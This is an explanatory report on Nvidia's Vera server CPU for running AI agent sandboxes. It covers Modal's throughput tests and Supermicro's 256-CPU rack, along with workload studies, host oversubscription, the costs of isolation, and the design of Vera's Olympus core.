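# Nvidia's Vera server CPU for AI agents: Modal's tests and Supermicro's rack, October 2026

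## What Modal and Supermicro announced in October 2026

Vera is a server central processing unit (CPU) from Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia sells Vera in a joint system with its GPUs and also on its own, where it competes with server CPUs from Intel and AMD. Both October 2026 announcements concerned the standalone version. On October 19, the cloud company Modal said it planned to add Vera to the service in which AI agents run code, after internal tests showed up to twice the throughput of a comparable Intel machine. On October 22, the server maker Supermicro introduced a liquid-cooled rack of 256 Vera CPUs for the same kind of work.

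### Agents, sandboxes and the chips beneath them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has software tools carry it out, and reads the result. For example, a developer might ask an agent to find out why an online shop refunds the wrong amount of tax. The model first issues a command to search the project's files for the refund code. A computer runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model reads them, edits one file, and issues a command to compile the program, or translate its source code into instructions a processor can execute. Next it runs the project's tests. Two fail, so the model reads the error messages, changes the file again, recompiles, and stops once every test passes. A small repair might take a dozen such rounds, and larger jobs take many more. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes benchmark tasks in which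 a model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls.

This work uses both GPUs and CPUs. A language model generates its next command by multiplying very large tables of numbers, which suits a GPU because its thousands of small arithmetic units apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Searching files, compiling and running tests involve long chains of varied instructions, where each step often depends on the one before. These tasks suit a CPU, which has far fewer but much more capable processing units. As Coutand (2026) explains in *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* on Nvidia's blog, an agent alternates between reasoning on a GPU and execution on a CPU until its task ends. The agent's share of the CPU has little to do during reasoning, and the model is idle while code compiles.

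A core is a processing unit of a CPU, and a thread is a single stream of instructions. Some cores run two threads at once, so that one can use the core's circuits while the other waits for data from memory. Because the two threads share those circuits, they usually get through more work than one thread would but less than two separate cores. Vera has 88 cores, which Nvidia calls Olympus, each with two threads, according to heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera*. The chip can therefore run 176 threads at once. A buyer comparing "CPUs" between two price lists needs to know whether each seller is counting cores or threads.

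Server CPUs also differ in their instruction set, the set of commands a chip can execute. Intel and AMD make chips for the x86 set, and most server software was first written for it. Vera uses a competing set from Arm, a British company that licenses its technology to chip designers. A program compiled for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip, so someone has to recompile it or find an Arm version. A script in a language such as Python can in principle run unchanged, but its interpreter and many of the libraries it calls need Arm versions. Our refund agent would run much the same on Vera if every tool it used existed for Arm, but a single missing tool could stop it at the first compile.

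Nobody has reviewed the code that an agent has just written. It may contain a mistake that deletes files, or it may come from a malicious customer. Cloud companies therefore run each agent's commands and code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other customers' work. One physical server, called the host, runs many sandboxes at once. Some are containers, which share the host's operating system, and others are virtual machines, which each have their own. Modal's *Best GPU-Enabled Sandboxes for AI Agents in 2026*, which is partly an advertisement, lists what customers should look for in a sandbox service: secure isolation, room for many simultaneous sessions, consistent startup under load, and access to GPUs when a job needs them.

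Sharing a host works well as long as most sandboxes are quiet. When several start compiling in the same second, they compete for the same cores and memory, and all of them slow down. Engineers call this contention, and because of it they measure throughput and latency separately. Throughput is the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, and latency is the time one task, or one step of it, takes. In an invented example, host A runs 40 compile jobs at once and finishes each in 30 seconds, while host B runs 100 at once and finishes each in 60 seconds. Host B has higher throughput, at 100 jobs a minute against 80, but host A has lower latency because each job finishes in half the time. The machine's owner earns money from throughput, while the customer notices latency. NVIDIA argues that agents need both high throughput and low latency, because operators launch thousands of environments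 together and each one needs a fast core for its own complicated code.

### Modal's plan

Modal rents out computing power on demand to AI developers, including environments called sandboxes. According to *Modal Claims NVIDIA Vera CPUs Offer 2X Throughput Over Intel And AMD* (Killian, 2026), Modal's commercial problem is to run as many sandboxes as it can without letting one customer's work disturb another's, although each sandbox may sit idle and then suddenly need a lot of CPU.

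Modal is large enough for its choice of processor to interest others. According to InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026), two of its staff engineers, Colin Weld and Connor Adams, described in September how they had rebuilt the sandbox system to support millions of simultaneous sandboxes and create tens of thousands per second. On October 14, five days before the Vera post, Modal said that its annualized revenue run rate had passed $1 billion and that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Accel. Those figures are from EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026), one of the first reports of the plan, published late on October 19.

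Modal plans to add Vera to its sandbox service and to work with Nvidia and cloud providers to enlarge its fleet, a narrower commitment than some headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested* (2026) dates the delivery of Modal's first Vera server, possibly its only one, to the week before the October 19 post that announced the plan. Modal's sandboxes were still running on x86 processors, and the company said it would have to adapt its infrastructure and the system that builds customers' software images, the packaged files from which a sandbox starts. As of October 20, it had not said when customers could use sandboxes on Vera.

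Modal's chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, told Reuters that the company would keep using Intel and AMD processors alongside Vera and choose whichever hardware performs best for a given job. The plan therefore carries fairly little risk, because if Vera turns out to be slow at some class of work, Modal can send that work to another machine. A smaller operator with a single type of server would not have that option.

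On October 20, Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*, drawing on Reuters, applied the twofold figure to both Modal's existing AMD and Intel processors, as did Killian's headline. But EconoTimes and the body of Killian's article attribute the result to a single comparison with an Intel Granite Rapids system. AMD owners would need a measurement against a named AMD chip before relying on the headline.

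Modal wants the chip because its workloads share hosts. The company says that one host can carry hundreds of containers and virtual machines, and that a single workload's CPU use can jump to ten times its baseline while it installs software. If a host completes more work under that load, Modal can place more sandboxes on it without slowing each one. The company also hopes for a gain in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Expensive GPUs may sit idle during this training until the CPU work of an attempt is finished. Both gains remain projections, since Modal measured its own benchmark and not the work of paying customers.

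The plan mentions cloud providers, and Modal pools capacity from 17 clouds, according to an interview with Modal's Akshat Bubna on the podcast Latent Space. Unless Modal buys servers itself, it can expand its Vera fleet only as fast as those providers install the chip. That may be part of why Modal gave no date, though the porting work would be reason enough.

### Supermicro's rack

Supermicro (Super Micro Computer) makes servers and, increasingly, the equipment around them, which it sells as Data Center Building Block Solutions (DCBBS). According to a June 1 release, DCBBS covers computing, storage, networking, liquid cooling, power distribution and site infrastructure (Supermicro, 2026). Supermicro's customers buy the machines, rather than renting time on them as Modal's do, and have to find the building, electricity and staff themselves.

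In a release dated October 22, Supermicro (2026) added a Vera rack to this range. It presented the rack as dedicated capacity for agent sandboxes, to complement the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack of GPUs and Vera CPUs for running and training models. dpa-AFX reported the news the same day in *Supermicro Unveils Liquid-cooled NVIDIA Vera CPU Rack For Agentic AI Workloads* (2026). ServerNews, a Russian trade site, gave a much fuller account two days later in *Supermicro представила стойку с 256 процессорами NVIDIA Vera на жидкостном охлаждении* (2026) ("Supermicro introduced a rack with 256 liquid-cooled NVIDIA Vera processors").

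A customer can install the rack beside an NVL72 or run it alone. ServerNews lists the stand-alone uses as coordinating agents, hosting sandboxes, database operations, cluster management and scheduling, data analysis, and large software build pipelines. Supermicro's engineers provide support during and after installation. ServerNews doesn't mention a buyer, price or delivery date.

On September 23, Supermicro (2026) announced that it was "now shipping" NVL72 racks. A month later, it said only that it "introduces" the CPU rack. Supermicro may have units ready, but the October release does not promise delivery, so a buyer with a deadline has reason to ask for a date.

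Nvidia had already announced the basic design, a rack of 256 liquid-cooled Vera CPUs, in March (StorageNewsletter, 2026). It based the rack on MGX, a modular server architecture with 80 supporting partners. Supermicro contributes its own cooling system, factory work and service. In an earlier release, Supermicro had also described a smaller server, then still in development, that has two Vera CPUs and takes Nvidia graphics cards. A server of that size is a more natural starting point than a full rack for a team that runs a few hundred sandboxes.

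Like Modal, Supermicro is keeping its other suppliers. ServerNews notes that Supermicro had already presented servers for AMD's coming Venice generation, and heise online describes dense x86 machines in its catalogue. Supermicro will sell whichever processor a customer wants, so the fact that it offers a Vera rack is weak evidence that Vera is the better chip. Modal's decision is somewhat stronger evidence, because Modal itself will be affected by how well the chip performs.

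Vera became easier to obtain soon afterwards. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported on October 28 that stand-alone Vera was generally available in Oracle's cloud, so customers can try the chip without buying one. Coutand's post of November 5 names the AI search company Perplexity among the early adopters. Other companies had received Vera before Modal and Supermicro did. By late August, Nvidia had delivered Vera systems to Oracle, Amazon's cloud division AWS and three AI laboratories (NVIDIA, 2026).

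### Questions for a buyer

Neither announcement is enough to decide whether to run agents on Vera, because other companies' workloads may differ from Modal's and Supermicro is selling the rack. The decision depends on the following questions, which are best answered in order because a poor answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What do the agents actually ask of a CPU? An agent that mostly waits for a model or a website will gain little from a faster chip, while one that compiles all day may gain a lot.
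2. Which figures in Vera's specification bear on that work, and which are beside the point?
3. How does the machine behave when many sandboxes are busy at once, and how can a buyer test this with their own tasks?
4. Do tests by people other than Modal point the same way, including tests against AMD's chips?
5. Should the comparison be per core, per chip, per watt or per dollar? A chip can win on one of these and lose on another.
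6. Which programs, libraries and images need an Arm version, and who will do the work of moving them?
7. How many sandboxes will run at the busiest hour, and do they justify 256 CPUs with the power and liquid cooling that such a rack requires?
8. How secure is Nvidia's place in a market that Intel and AMD lead? A buyer who ports software to Arm and plumbs a building for these racks will want several further generations of the chip.

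## Working out what AI agents need from a CPU

An operator can find out what its agents need from a CPU by recording a few hundred real tasks. The recording should show how long each agent waited for the model, how long its tools ran, and how much CPU and memory its sandbox used each second. The operator can use the timings to estimate how much one agent would gain from a faster chip, and the CPU and memory use to work out how many agents can share a host.

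### One turn of an agent

Suppose that the agent repairing the shop's tax refunds has just edited a file and now needs to run the tests.

1. The agent framework, the program that connects the model to its tools, sends the model the conversation so far. A GPU generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Exstill* (2026) gives about two milliseconds per token for a small model serving one conversation, so a turn of a thousand tokens takes two to three seconds. The tool cannot start until the model has written the whole command.
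2. The framework, running on a CPU, picks the tool's name and arguments out of the reply.
3. The sandbox's operating system starts a process for the test program, loads the program and its libraries from disk, and gives it memory.
4. The process does the work. It may compile the changed files, start further processes, and read and write hundreds of small files.
5. The framework collects the output, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again.

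The CPU handles steps 2 to 5, and step 4 usually takes longest. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed these steps in 144 runs of software repair tasks, using the agent program Claude Code with two models. Reading or editing a file took under half a second, while a shell command took four to six seconds on average. Running tests took 73% of the shell time with one model and 45% with the other, and installing packages took about 10%. Test suites are therefore the first place for operators to look for ways to speed up agents that repair software.

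Some turns start several tools at once. NVIDIA describes an agent's work by its length (the number of consecutive steps) and its width (the amount of work that runs in parallel at each step). Faster cores finish a long chain of steps sooner. More cores help only when the work is wide or when many agents share the machine.

The model's randomness can make a comparison between two chips unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. Choi, Park and colleagues avoided this in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) by recording the model's replies once and replaying them, so every later run carried out the same commands. An operator can make such recordings before it has new hardware to test.

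### The CPU's share of a task

Three studies measured how agents divide their time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) ran five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Granite Rapids CPU and a slower GPU, and the other had Nvidia's Grace CPU, Vera's predecessor, and a faster GPU. Choi and colleagues ran seven benchmarks in a cloud virtual machine with 24 AMD virtual CPUs and called Google's Gemini 3 Flash model over the internet. Zheng and colleagues used a 24-core Intel desktop chip.

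| Kind of work | Share of task time in local tools | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a local document store | 81–83%, or up to 89% on the machine with the faster GPU | Raj and colleagues |
| Answering questions from a local document store | 62% | Choi and colleagues |
| Writing or repairing code | 25–38%, or up to 65% on the machine with the faster GPU | Raj and colleagues |
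| Writing or repairing code | 39% | Choi and colleagues |
| Writing or repairing code | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for starting the container and agent | Zheng and colleagues |
| Searching the web | 10.5% | Choi and colleagues |

What an agent needs from a CPU depends heavily on the kind of work it does. Choi's web-search agents spent 49% of their time waiting for other companies' web services, which a new CPU would not shorten. For coding, the share of time spent on tools ranges from 13% to 65%, too widely to give a reliable figure for other systems. Part of the spread comes from the speed of the model, because tools take up a larger share of the total time when the model replies sooner. Raj and colleagues attribute their rise to 65% to the faster GPU, although their two machines also had different CPUs. Two of the paper's five authors work for Intel, which has an interest in showing that CPUs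 matter, but Choi's 39% for coding is close to the top of the paper's range for the Intel machine.

Most of the start-up time that Zheng and colleagues measured went to the container software, which had to change the ownership records of files in images averaging 3.5 gigabytes. A service that keeps sandboxes ready can avoid much of this delay. *Readie* (2026) describes a sandbox that starts from saved snapshots. Agents using it finished two data-analysis benchmarks 1.2 times as fast. A buyer should time start-up separately, because better software may remove the delay without a new chip.

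### What a faster CPU saves

Amdahl's law, which NVIDIA cites in its case for Vera, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to that part, and the part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Take a task of 100 seconds, of which the model uses 60 and the CPU 40. A CPU twice as fast cuts its part to 20 seconds, so the task takes 80 seconds. That is 20% shorter, or 1.25 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast CPU would leave the 60 seconds of model time. Nvidia advertises up to 1.5 times the sandbox performance of competing x86 chips, and a gain of that size would shorten this task by about 13%.

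Choi's web-search agents spent 10.5% of their time in local tools, so doubling the CPU's speed would save about 5% of their total time. Raj and colleagues measured 65% for one coding benchmark, where doubling the speed would save almost a third. A faster CPU also helps more as models get faster. If the model's time fell from 60 seconds to 30, the CPU would account for 40 of the remaining 70 seconds, and doubling its speed would shorten the task by 29%.

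These estimates assume, too generously, that a faster CPU speeds up everything a tool does. A tool may also wait for a disk, a network or a timer. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 command-line tasks on an Intel desktop chip and subtracted the time the model took. When they raised the clock speed by a factor of 2.2, from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, the median task's remaining time improved by a factor of only 1.154. Amdahl's formula gives that result if only about a quarter of the remaining time depended on the clock speed. With eight agents running together, the factor was 1.341, which corresponds to nearly half.

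More cores helped a single agent even less in that experiment. Going from one core to four made the median task at most about 5% faster, and going from four to eight added almost nothing. Document search can gain much more from extra cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite a result from Choi's team in which one document-search benchmark ran 13 times as fast with eight cores as with two, under one setting for the model's speed. A thirteenfold gain from four times the cores suggests that requests had been queuing for the CPU.

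### Many sandboxes on one host

A host's owner wants to fit as many sandboxes on it as possible, and most of them are idle at any moment. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a production sandbox service for training, reports that sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found the same pattern in more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, with long quiet periods and sharp spikes in CPU and memory use during tool calls. Zheng and colleagues measured bursts of only one or two seconds, so a chart of one-minute averages will hide most of them.

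When sandboxes use little CPU, a host's owner may oversubscribe it, promising more CPU in total than it has. To illustrate the risk with a hypothetical example, a host has 100 cores, and each sandbox uses 0.2 of a core at rest and 2 cores in a burst. That tenfold jump matches what Modal reports during software installation, according to EconoTimes. Each sandbox is in a burst 10% of the time, independently of the others.

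With 200 sandboxes, the owner has promised 400 cores, but average demand is only 76. The host runs short when 34 or more sandboxes burst together. The chance of this is about 0.15%, or one moment in 650, calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of simultaneous bursts. If the owner adds 40 sandboxes, average demand rises to 91 cores, still below the host's 100, but 29 simultaneous bursts are now enough to exhaust the host. The chance of 29 or more is 17%, or about one moment in six.

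Faster cores make the host less likely to run short, a benefit that Amdahl's law for one agent does not capture. If they halved the length of each burst, a sandbox would be bursting about 5% of the time, and the host with 240 sandboxes would run short less than 0.01% of the time. The best argument for buying a fast CPU for agents is that the owner could sell noticeably more sandboxes on the same machine, even though a customer might barely notice the difference in one task.

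Real bursts, however, are not independent. *TideSand* (2026) points out that several agents may receive model responses at the same time and start heavy tools together, causing contention even when average use is moderate. One training run in *Sandman* started 64 attempts within a second. If 64 of our original 200 sandboxes burst at once while the rest stayed quiet, they would need 155 cores in total. An operator should therefore replay its own recorded arrival times rather than rely on the binomial estimate alone.

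Agents can run slower when they share cores, even when the total number of cores is the same. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, which Adiletta and colleagues cite, eight coding agents ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 to itself. The experiment did not show which part of the hardware caused the slowdown, but shared caches and memory channels are plausible causes.

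Memory may run out before CPU does. Zheng's agents used on average only 8–13% of one core, but a task's memory could peak at 2–4 gigabytes. If the operator reserved that peak for every agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 of them while using less than 36% of its CPU capacity. Oversubscribing memory would fit more agents, but a memory shortage does more damage than a CPU shortage. A process that has to wait for a core finishes late, whereas the operating system may kill a process when memory runs out, and the agent can lose its work. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested bursts in which the submitted jobs' combined peak memory reached 8.6 times what the host had. Starting every job at once caused severe delays, timeouts and out-of-memory failures, but all the jobs finished when software held some of them back.

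Delaying work can also ease CPU contention. Choi and colleagues held some tool calls until cores were free and divided the cores by type of task. CPU-heavy tasks ran up to 5.4 times as fast, and average latency across a mix of tasks fell by about 32%. Some operators might gain more from a better scheduler than from a new chip, and the scheduler would also work on the servers they already have.

### What isolation costs

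The sandbox itself uses some of the CPU. A plain container shares the host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and devices. Programs run almost as fast inside the container as outside it, but a flaw in the shared kernel could let one customer's code reach another's.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, places a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts every system call, the request a program makes when it opens a file or a network connection, for example. Each interception takes CPU time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2–5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20–40% on sequential file reads. It calls the file overhead harmless because its agents mostly wait for a model. That reasoning would not hold for an agent that compiles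 code, where thousands of file operations stand between one model call and the next. *Sandlock* (2026) likewise notes that gVisor can slow build tools and cause compatibility problems with them.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. AWS runs customers' code in microVMs called Firecracker, and the agent sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (2026). Each microVM has to boot a kernel, and the processor does extra work when the guest system needs something from the host. *Sandlock* argues that the machinery of a container or a microVM can be excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. An operator can spread that overhead across calls by keeping one sandbox open for a whole task.

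Stronger isolation can make performance steadier. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-heavy program for 80 minutes and added a disruptive neighbor every ten minutes, up to seven. In plain containers, the program slowed as neighbors arrived because they competed for the same locks in the shared kernel. gVisor started at a lower speed. Firecracker held steady because each microVM claimed its memory from the host at the start and then managed it itself. But memory held by one microVM is harder to lend to others, so an operator that oversubscribes memory gives up part of the benefit.

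A buyer should test a chip with the same isolation that the sandboxes will use in production. The cloud company DeepInfra reports its own CPU tests in plain containers, to show the chip's speed, and in microVMs, because it runs untrusted agents in them.

### Training agents and serving users

Reinforcement learning runs the same kinds of tools but places different demands on the host, because a training run starts attempts in large batches, while a user starts one task and waits for it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that a typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes and that the largest jobs request up to 32,000. In *Sandman*, runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each. Requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Every request passes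 through shared scheduling and network setup, so a host can be slow to create sandboxes even when its cores are free.

NVIDIA says that during training, some CPU evaluations of a model's attempts finish too late to influence the next training step, which wastes the GPU time spent generating those attempts. The slowest attempts therefore matter more than the average one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of running late, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of including at least one late attempt. An operator buying CPUs for training should record the slowest 1% of tool calls as well as the median.

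Conditions on the host can also change what the model learns. *Sandman* tested 500 reference patches, known correct fixes for software bugs, under different execution conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. A model in training could therefore be rewarded for code in one sandbox but not in another. A slow or crowded host could have the same effect by making correct code exceed its time limit.

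### How resource limits change agents' scores

Anthropic measured this kind of effect in February 2026 by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under different CPU and memory limits. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous settings, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) gives the number of settings as six.

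The extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures, up to about three times the amount each task specified. At that level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, while the change in the overall score stayed within the noise. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. With more memory, for example, an agent can install a large library or run a heavy test suite that would crash a smaller sandbox. An operator that tightens limits to fit more sandboxes on a host may therefore make its agents fail more often.

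In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses when each agent system had to handle a stream of tasks under shared CPU and memory limits. On heavy workloads, all five systems scored 13 to 23 points lower than when they did the same tasks one at a time. Median CPU use stayed below 30% while tasks waited, so a shortage of cores was probably not the main cause. The agents had to decide which tasks to run together, and a simple rule of running two tasks at a time came within four points of the best agent's own scheduling.

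Benchmark scores can also differ by a few points without any change in hardware. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. A buyer who ran a benchmark once on each of two identical machines could therefore see a six-point gap. For a fair comparison, the buyer needs to set the same limits on both chips, run every task several times, and record failed tasks as well as time.

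## Reading Vera's specification

For over a decade, server CPUs have gained cores much faster than each core has gained speed. A top Intel Xeon had 14 to 18 cores in 2014 and one of AMD's Turin chips now has 128, but each core is only about twice as fast, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia is challenging 20 years of datacenter CPU design*, whose writer once led technical marketing at Intel. Cloud companies had good reason to want more cores because they rent out CPUs in small units. Nvidia chose fewer, larger cores for Vera, and most of the specification follows from that choice. It calls Vera a "max single-threaded CPU at scale", Ferreira (2026) reported in *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*.

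### From Grace to Vera

Nvidia used Vera's predecessor, Grace, mainly to drive its own GPUs. It licensed Grace's core, the Neoverse V2, from Arm, which offers the same design to other chipmakers. Nvidia designed Vera's Olympus core itself, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* points out that this also lowers the royalties it owes Arm.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
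| Cores and threads | 72 and 72 | 88 and 176 |
| Instructions decoded per cycle | 6 | 10 |
| Level 2 cache, per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Level 3 cache, shared | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Maximum memory | 480 GB, soldered | 1.5 TB, in removable modules |
| Power rating | 250 W | 250–450 W |

Vera has 22% more cores than Grace and more than twice the memory bandwidth, so each core gets nearly twice as much bandwidth. NVIDIA says Vera's Olympus cores do up to 50% more work per clock cycle than Grace's cores. Measurements on Grace, such as those by Raj and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to Vera's speed.

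### Inside the Olympus core

A core runs through several billion clock cycles a second. In each cycle it fetches instructions, decodes them into simpler operations and executes some of those. Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle, against eight for the Zen 5 core in AMD's Turin and six for Granite Rapids, according to ServeTheHome. Decoder width alone overstates the difference, because x86 cores keep recently decoded instructions in a small cache and can often skip the decoder. Olympus has no such cache. Nvidia argues in its July 2026 white paper, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, that this kind of cache works less well when a program's code is too big to fit, as with compilers and interpreters. Olympus instead has a 64-kilobyte cache for undecoded instructions, twice the size of Zen 5's.

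A wide core also has to predict which instructions come next. The online shop's refund code might use one tax rate if the customer lives abroad and another if not. Waiting for the result of that check would waste many cycles, so the core starts on the likelier branch. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards that work. Test suites and Python interpreters branch constantly, so better prediction should help an agent that runs them. Olympus uses a small neural network to predict the hardest branches, and can follow two jumps to other parts of the code in one cycle.

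Programs also wait for data. The refund code may look up the order, then the customer, then the address to find the customer's country, and each lookup needs the result of the one before. Olympus searches further ahead for instructions that do not depend on the missing data. It can also guess a value from earlier runs of the same code and check the guess later. But ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* points out that Nvidia has not published the size of the reorder buffer, which limits how far ahead the core can look. A buyer cannot work out from the specification how much these techniques will help.

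Caches shorten the wait by keeping recently used data close to the core. Each Olympus core has 96 kilobytes of very fast data cache and 2 megabytes of level 2 cache, and all the cores share the level 3 cache. A prefetcher fills the caches with data that the program will probably need soon. Most prefetchers handle regular sequences well, but Olympus also has one for indirect lookups, called a graph prefetcher. If a program reads a list of order numbers and then fetches each order, for example, the graph prefetcher learns how the numbers lead to the orders and fetches the orders early. ServeTheHome's reviewer knows of no similar prefetcher from AMD or Intel.

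Nvidia argues that agents need the graph prefetcher because they move through search indexes and code dependencies. Its main evidence comes from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. An agent that searches a large document store may do similar work, but there is less reason to expect a gain in compiling or testing. The core's six vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, matter mainly for data analysis, encryption and compression, so they are of little importance to an operator of coding agents.

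None of these features shortens the wait for a disk or a website. Larger caches and better prefetching could save some of the time that a higher clock speed did not in Adiletta's experiment, but only where the core was waiting for memory.

### Clock speed and power

A core's speed is the number of instructions it completes per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's white paper claims up to 1.9 times as many instructions per cycle as an x86 rival, but gives no clock speed. Even with a clock speed, instructions per second would not be enough to compare Vera with an x86 chip, because a compiler turns the same program into a different number of instructions for each instruction set. The time to finish a task is a safer measure.

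Clock speed also depends on how busy the chip is. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, the top Granite Rapids chip, at up to 3.9 gigahertz, but at 3.2 when all its cores are boosted. A sandbox running alone may therefore run faster than it would on a busy machine in production. Nvidia says Vera holds its single-thread speed better on a full chip because it relies less on a high clock speed. A buyer can check this by timing the same task alone and then with every core busy.

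Server makers can set Vera's power rating from 250 to 450 watts, though NVIDIA still labels its specification table preliminary. A lower setting eases cooling but probably slows the cores when all of them are busy. A test at 450 watts is therefore weak evidence of how a server will perform at 250, so buyers need to know which setting a published result used. According to the white paper, Vera's memory adds another 30 to 40 watts, while the memory in many large x86 servers uses well over 100.

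### When two customers share a core

Intel and AMD server cores commonly use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two threads share the core's circuits and each thread's speed depends on the other. Nvidia's Spatial Multithreading instead divides the core between the two threads. The divided parts include the execution units, caches and register files (which hold the values in use), according to TechSpot. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia built the execution hardware in pairs to make this possible.

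In an invented example, customers A and B each have one thread of the same core, and B's tests take 10 seconds when B has the core alone. With ordinary SMT, the tests might take 11 seconds while A waits for its model and 20 while A compiles. With a strict division, they might take 16 seconds in both cases. Strict division makes the tests' duration predictable, but B cannot use A's half of the core when A is idle. Since sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for a model, B would usually finish sooner with ordinary SMT.

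It therefore matters how strictly Nvidia divides resources between threads, and published accounts differ. ServeTheHome describes a fixed, reduced share for each thread. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* says it is unclear whether one thread can use the other's idle resources. Nvidia says that users can choose between faster threads and more threads while the machine is running, but does not explain how this works.

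Linux developers have produced better evidence. In *Linux Patches Posted To Fix ~2x Performance Drop For CPU Workloads*, the news site Phoronix reported that CPU-heavy programs could lose up to about half their speed on Vera Rubin. The fault was in the Linux scheduler, which assigns programs to cores. Vera's firmware reports clock speeds that differ between cores by about 5% either way, according to a March 2026 message on the Linux kernel mailing list. The scheduler preferred the cores with higher ratings, but Righi, in *[PATCH v2 0/2] sched/fair*, explains that those ratings overstate what a thread can deliver when the other thread on its core is busy. As a result, a program could share a core while other cores were idle.

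In a later patch, Righi tested a matrix multiplication with 88 threads. Placing one thread on each core raised throughput by 23%. Spreading the threads out should have gained little if every thread always had a fixed half of a core. A thread probably gets more than half of a core when it has the core to itself, and slows down when it shares the core with another busy thread. The patch made no measurable difference to a web workload that kept all the threads busy, since no empty cores remained. An older Linux version without these fixes could make Vera look much slower than it is, so anyone testing the chip should check the host's version.

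Nvidia suggests giving a sandbox's main program one thread and leaving the other for its timers, logging and network traffic. A chip used this way runs 88 busy sandboxes at full speed. An operator could instead sell all 176 threads separately, but the sandboxes would run slower. Keeping both threads for one customer is also the more cautious choice for security, because Nvidia presents splitting the core as a way to keep performance steady, not to prevent spying. Vera can also encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which Grace could not.

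### Why Nvidia kept the cores together

Many server CPUs consist of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, which cost less to make than one large piece. An AMD EPYC can have up to 16 chiplets with cores around a central one for input and output, and an Intel Xeon has up to three with cores. Nvidia put all 88 of Vera's cores on a single piece, or die, and used separate chiplets only for the memory controllers and the input and output.

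Data takes longer to travel between dies than within one, so a core on a chip with several dies may reach some memory quickly and the rest more slowly. Engineers call this non-uniform memory access (NUMA). The operating system can treat the machine as several NUMA domains and try to keep each program close to its data. According to Nvidia's white paper, a large two-socket x86 server can have up to 32 domains. A two-socket Vera server has two, one for each chip.

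Suppose a sandbox's memory is in one domain and all the nearby cores are busy when its tests start. The scheduler can make the sandbox wait or run the tests on a distant core, where each memory access takes longer. On Vera, any free core on the same chip can run them about equally well. The on-chip fabric, a network of links with a capacity of 3.4 TB/s, connects every core to the shared cache and the memory controllers. The same task should therefore take about the same time wherever it runs, which helps most when a host is crowded.

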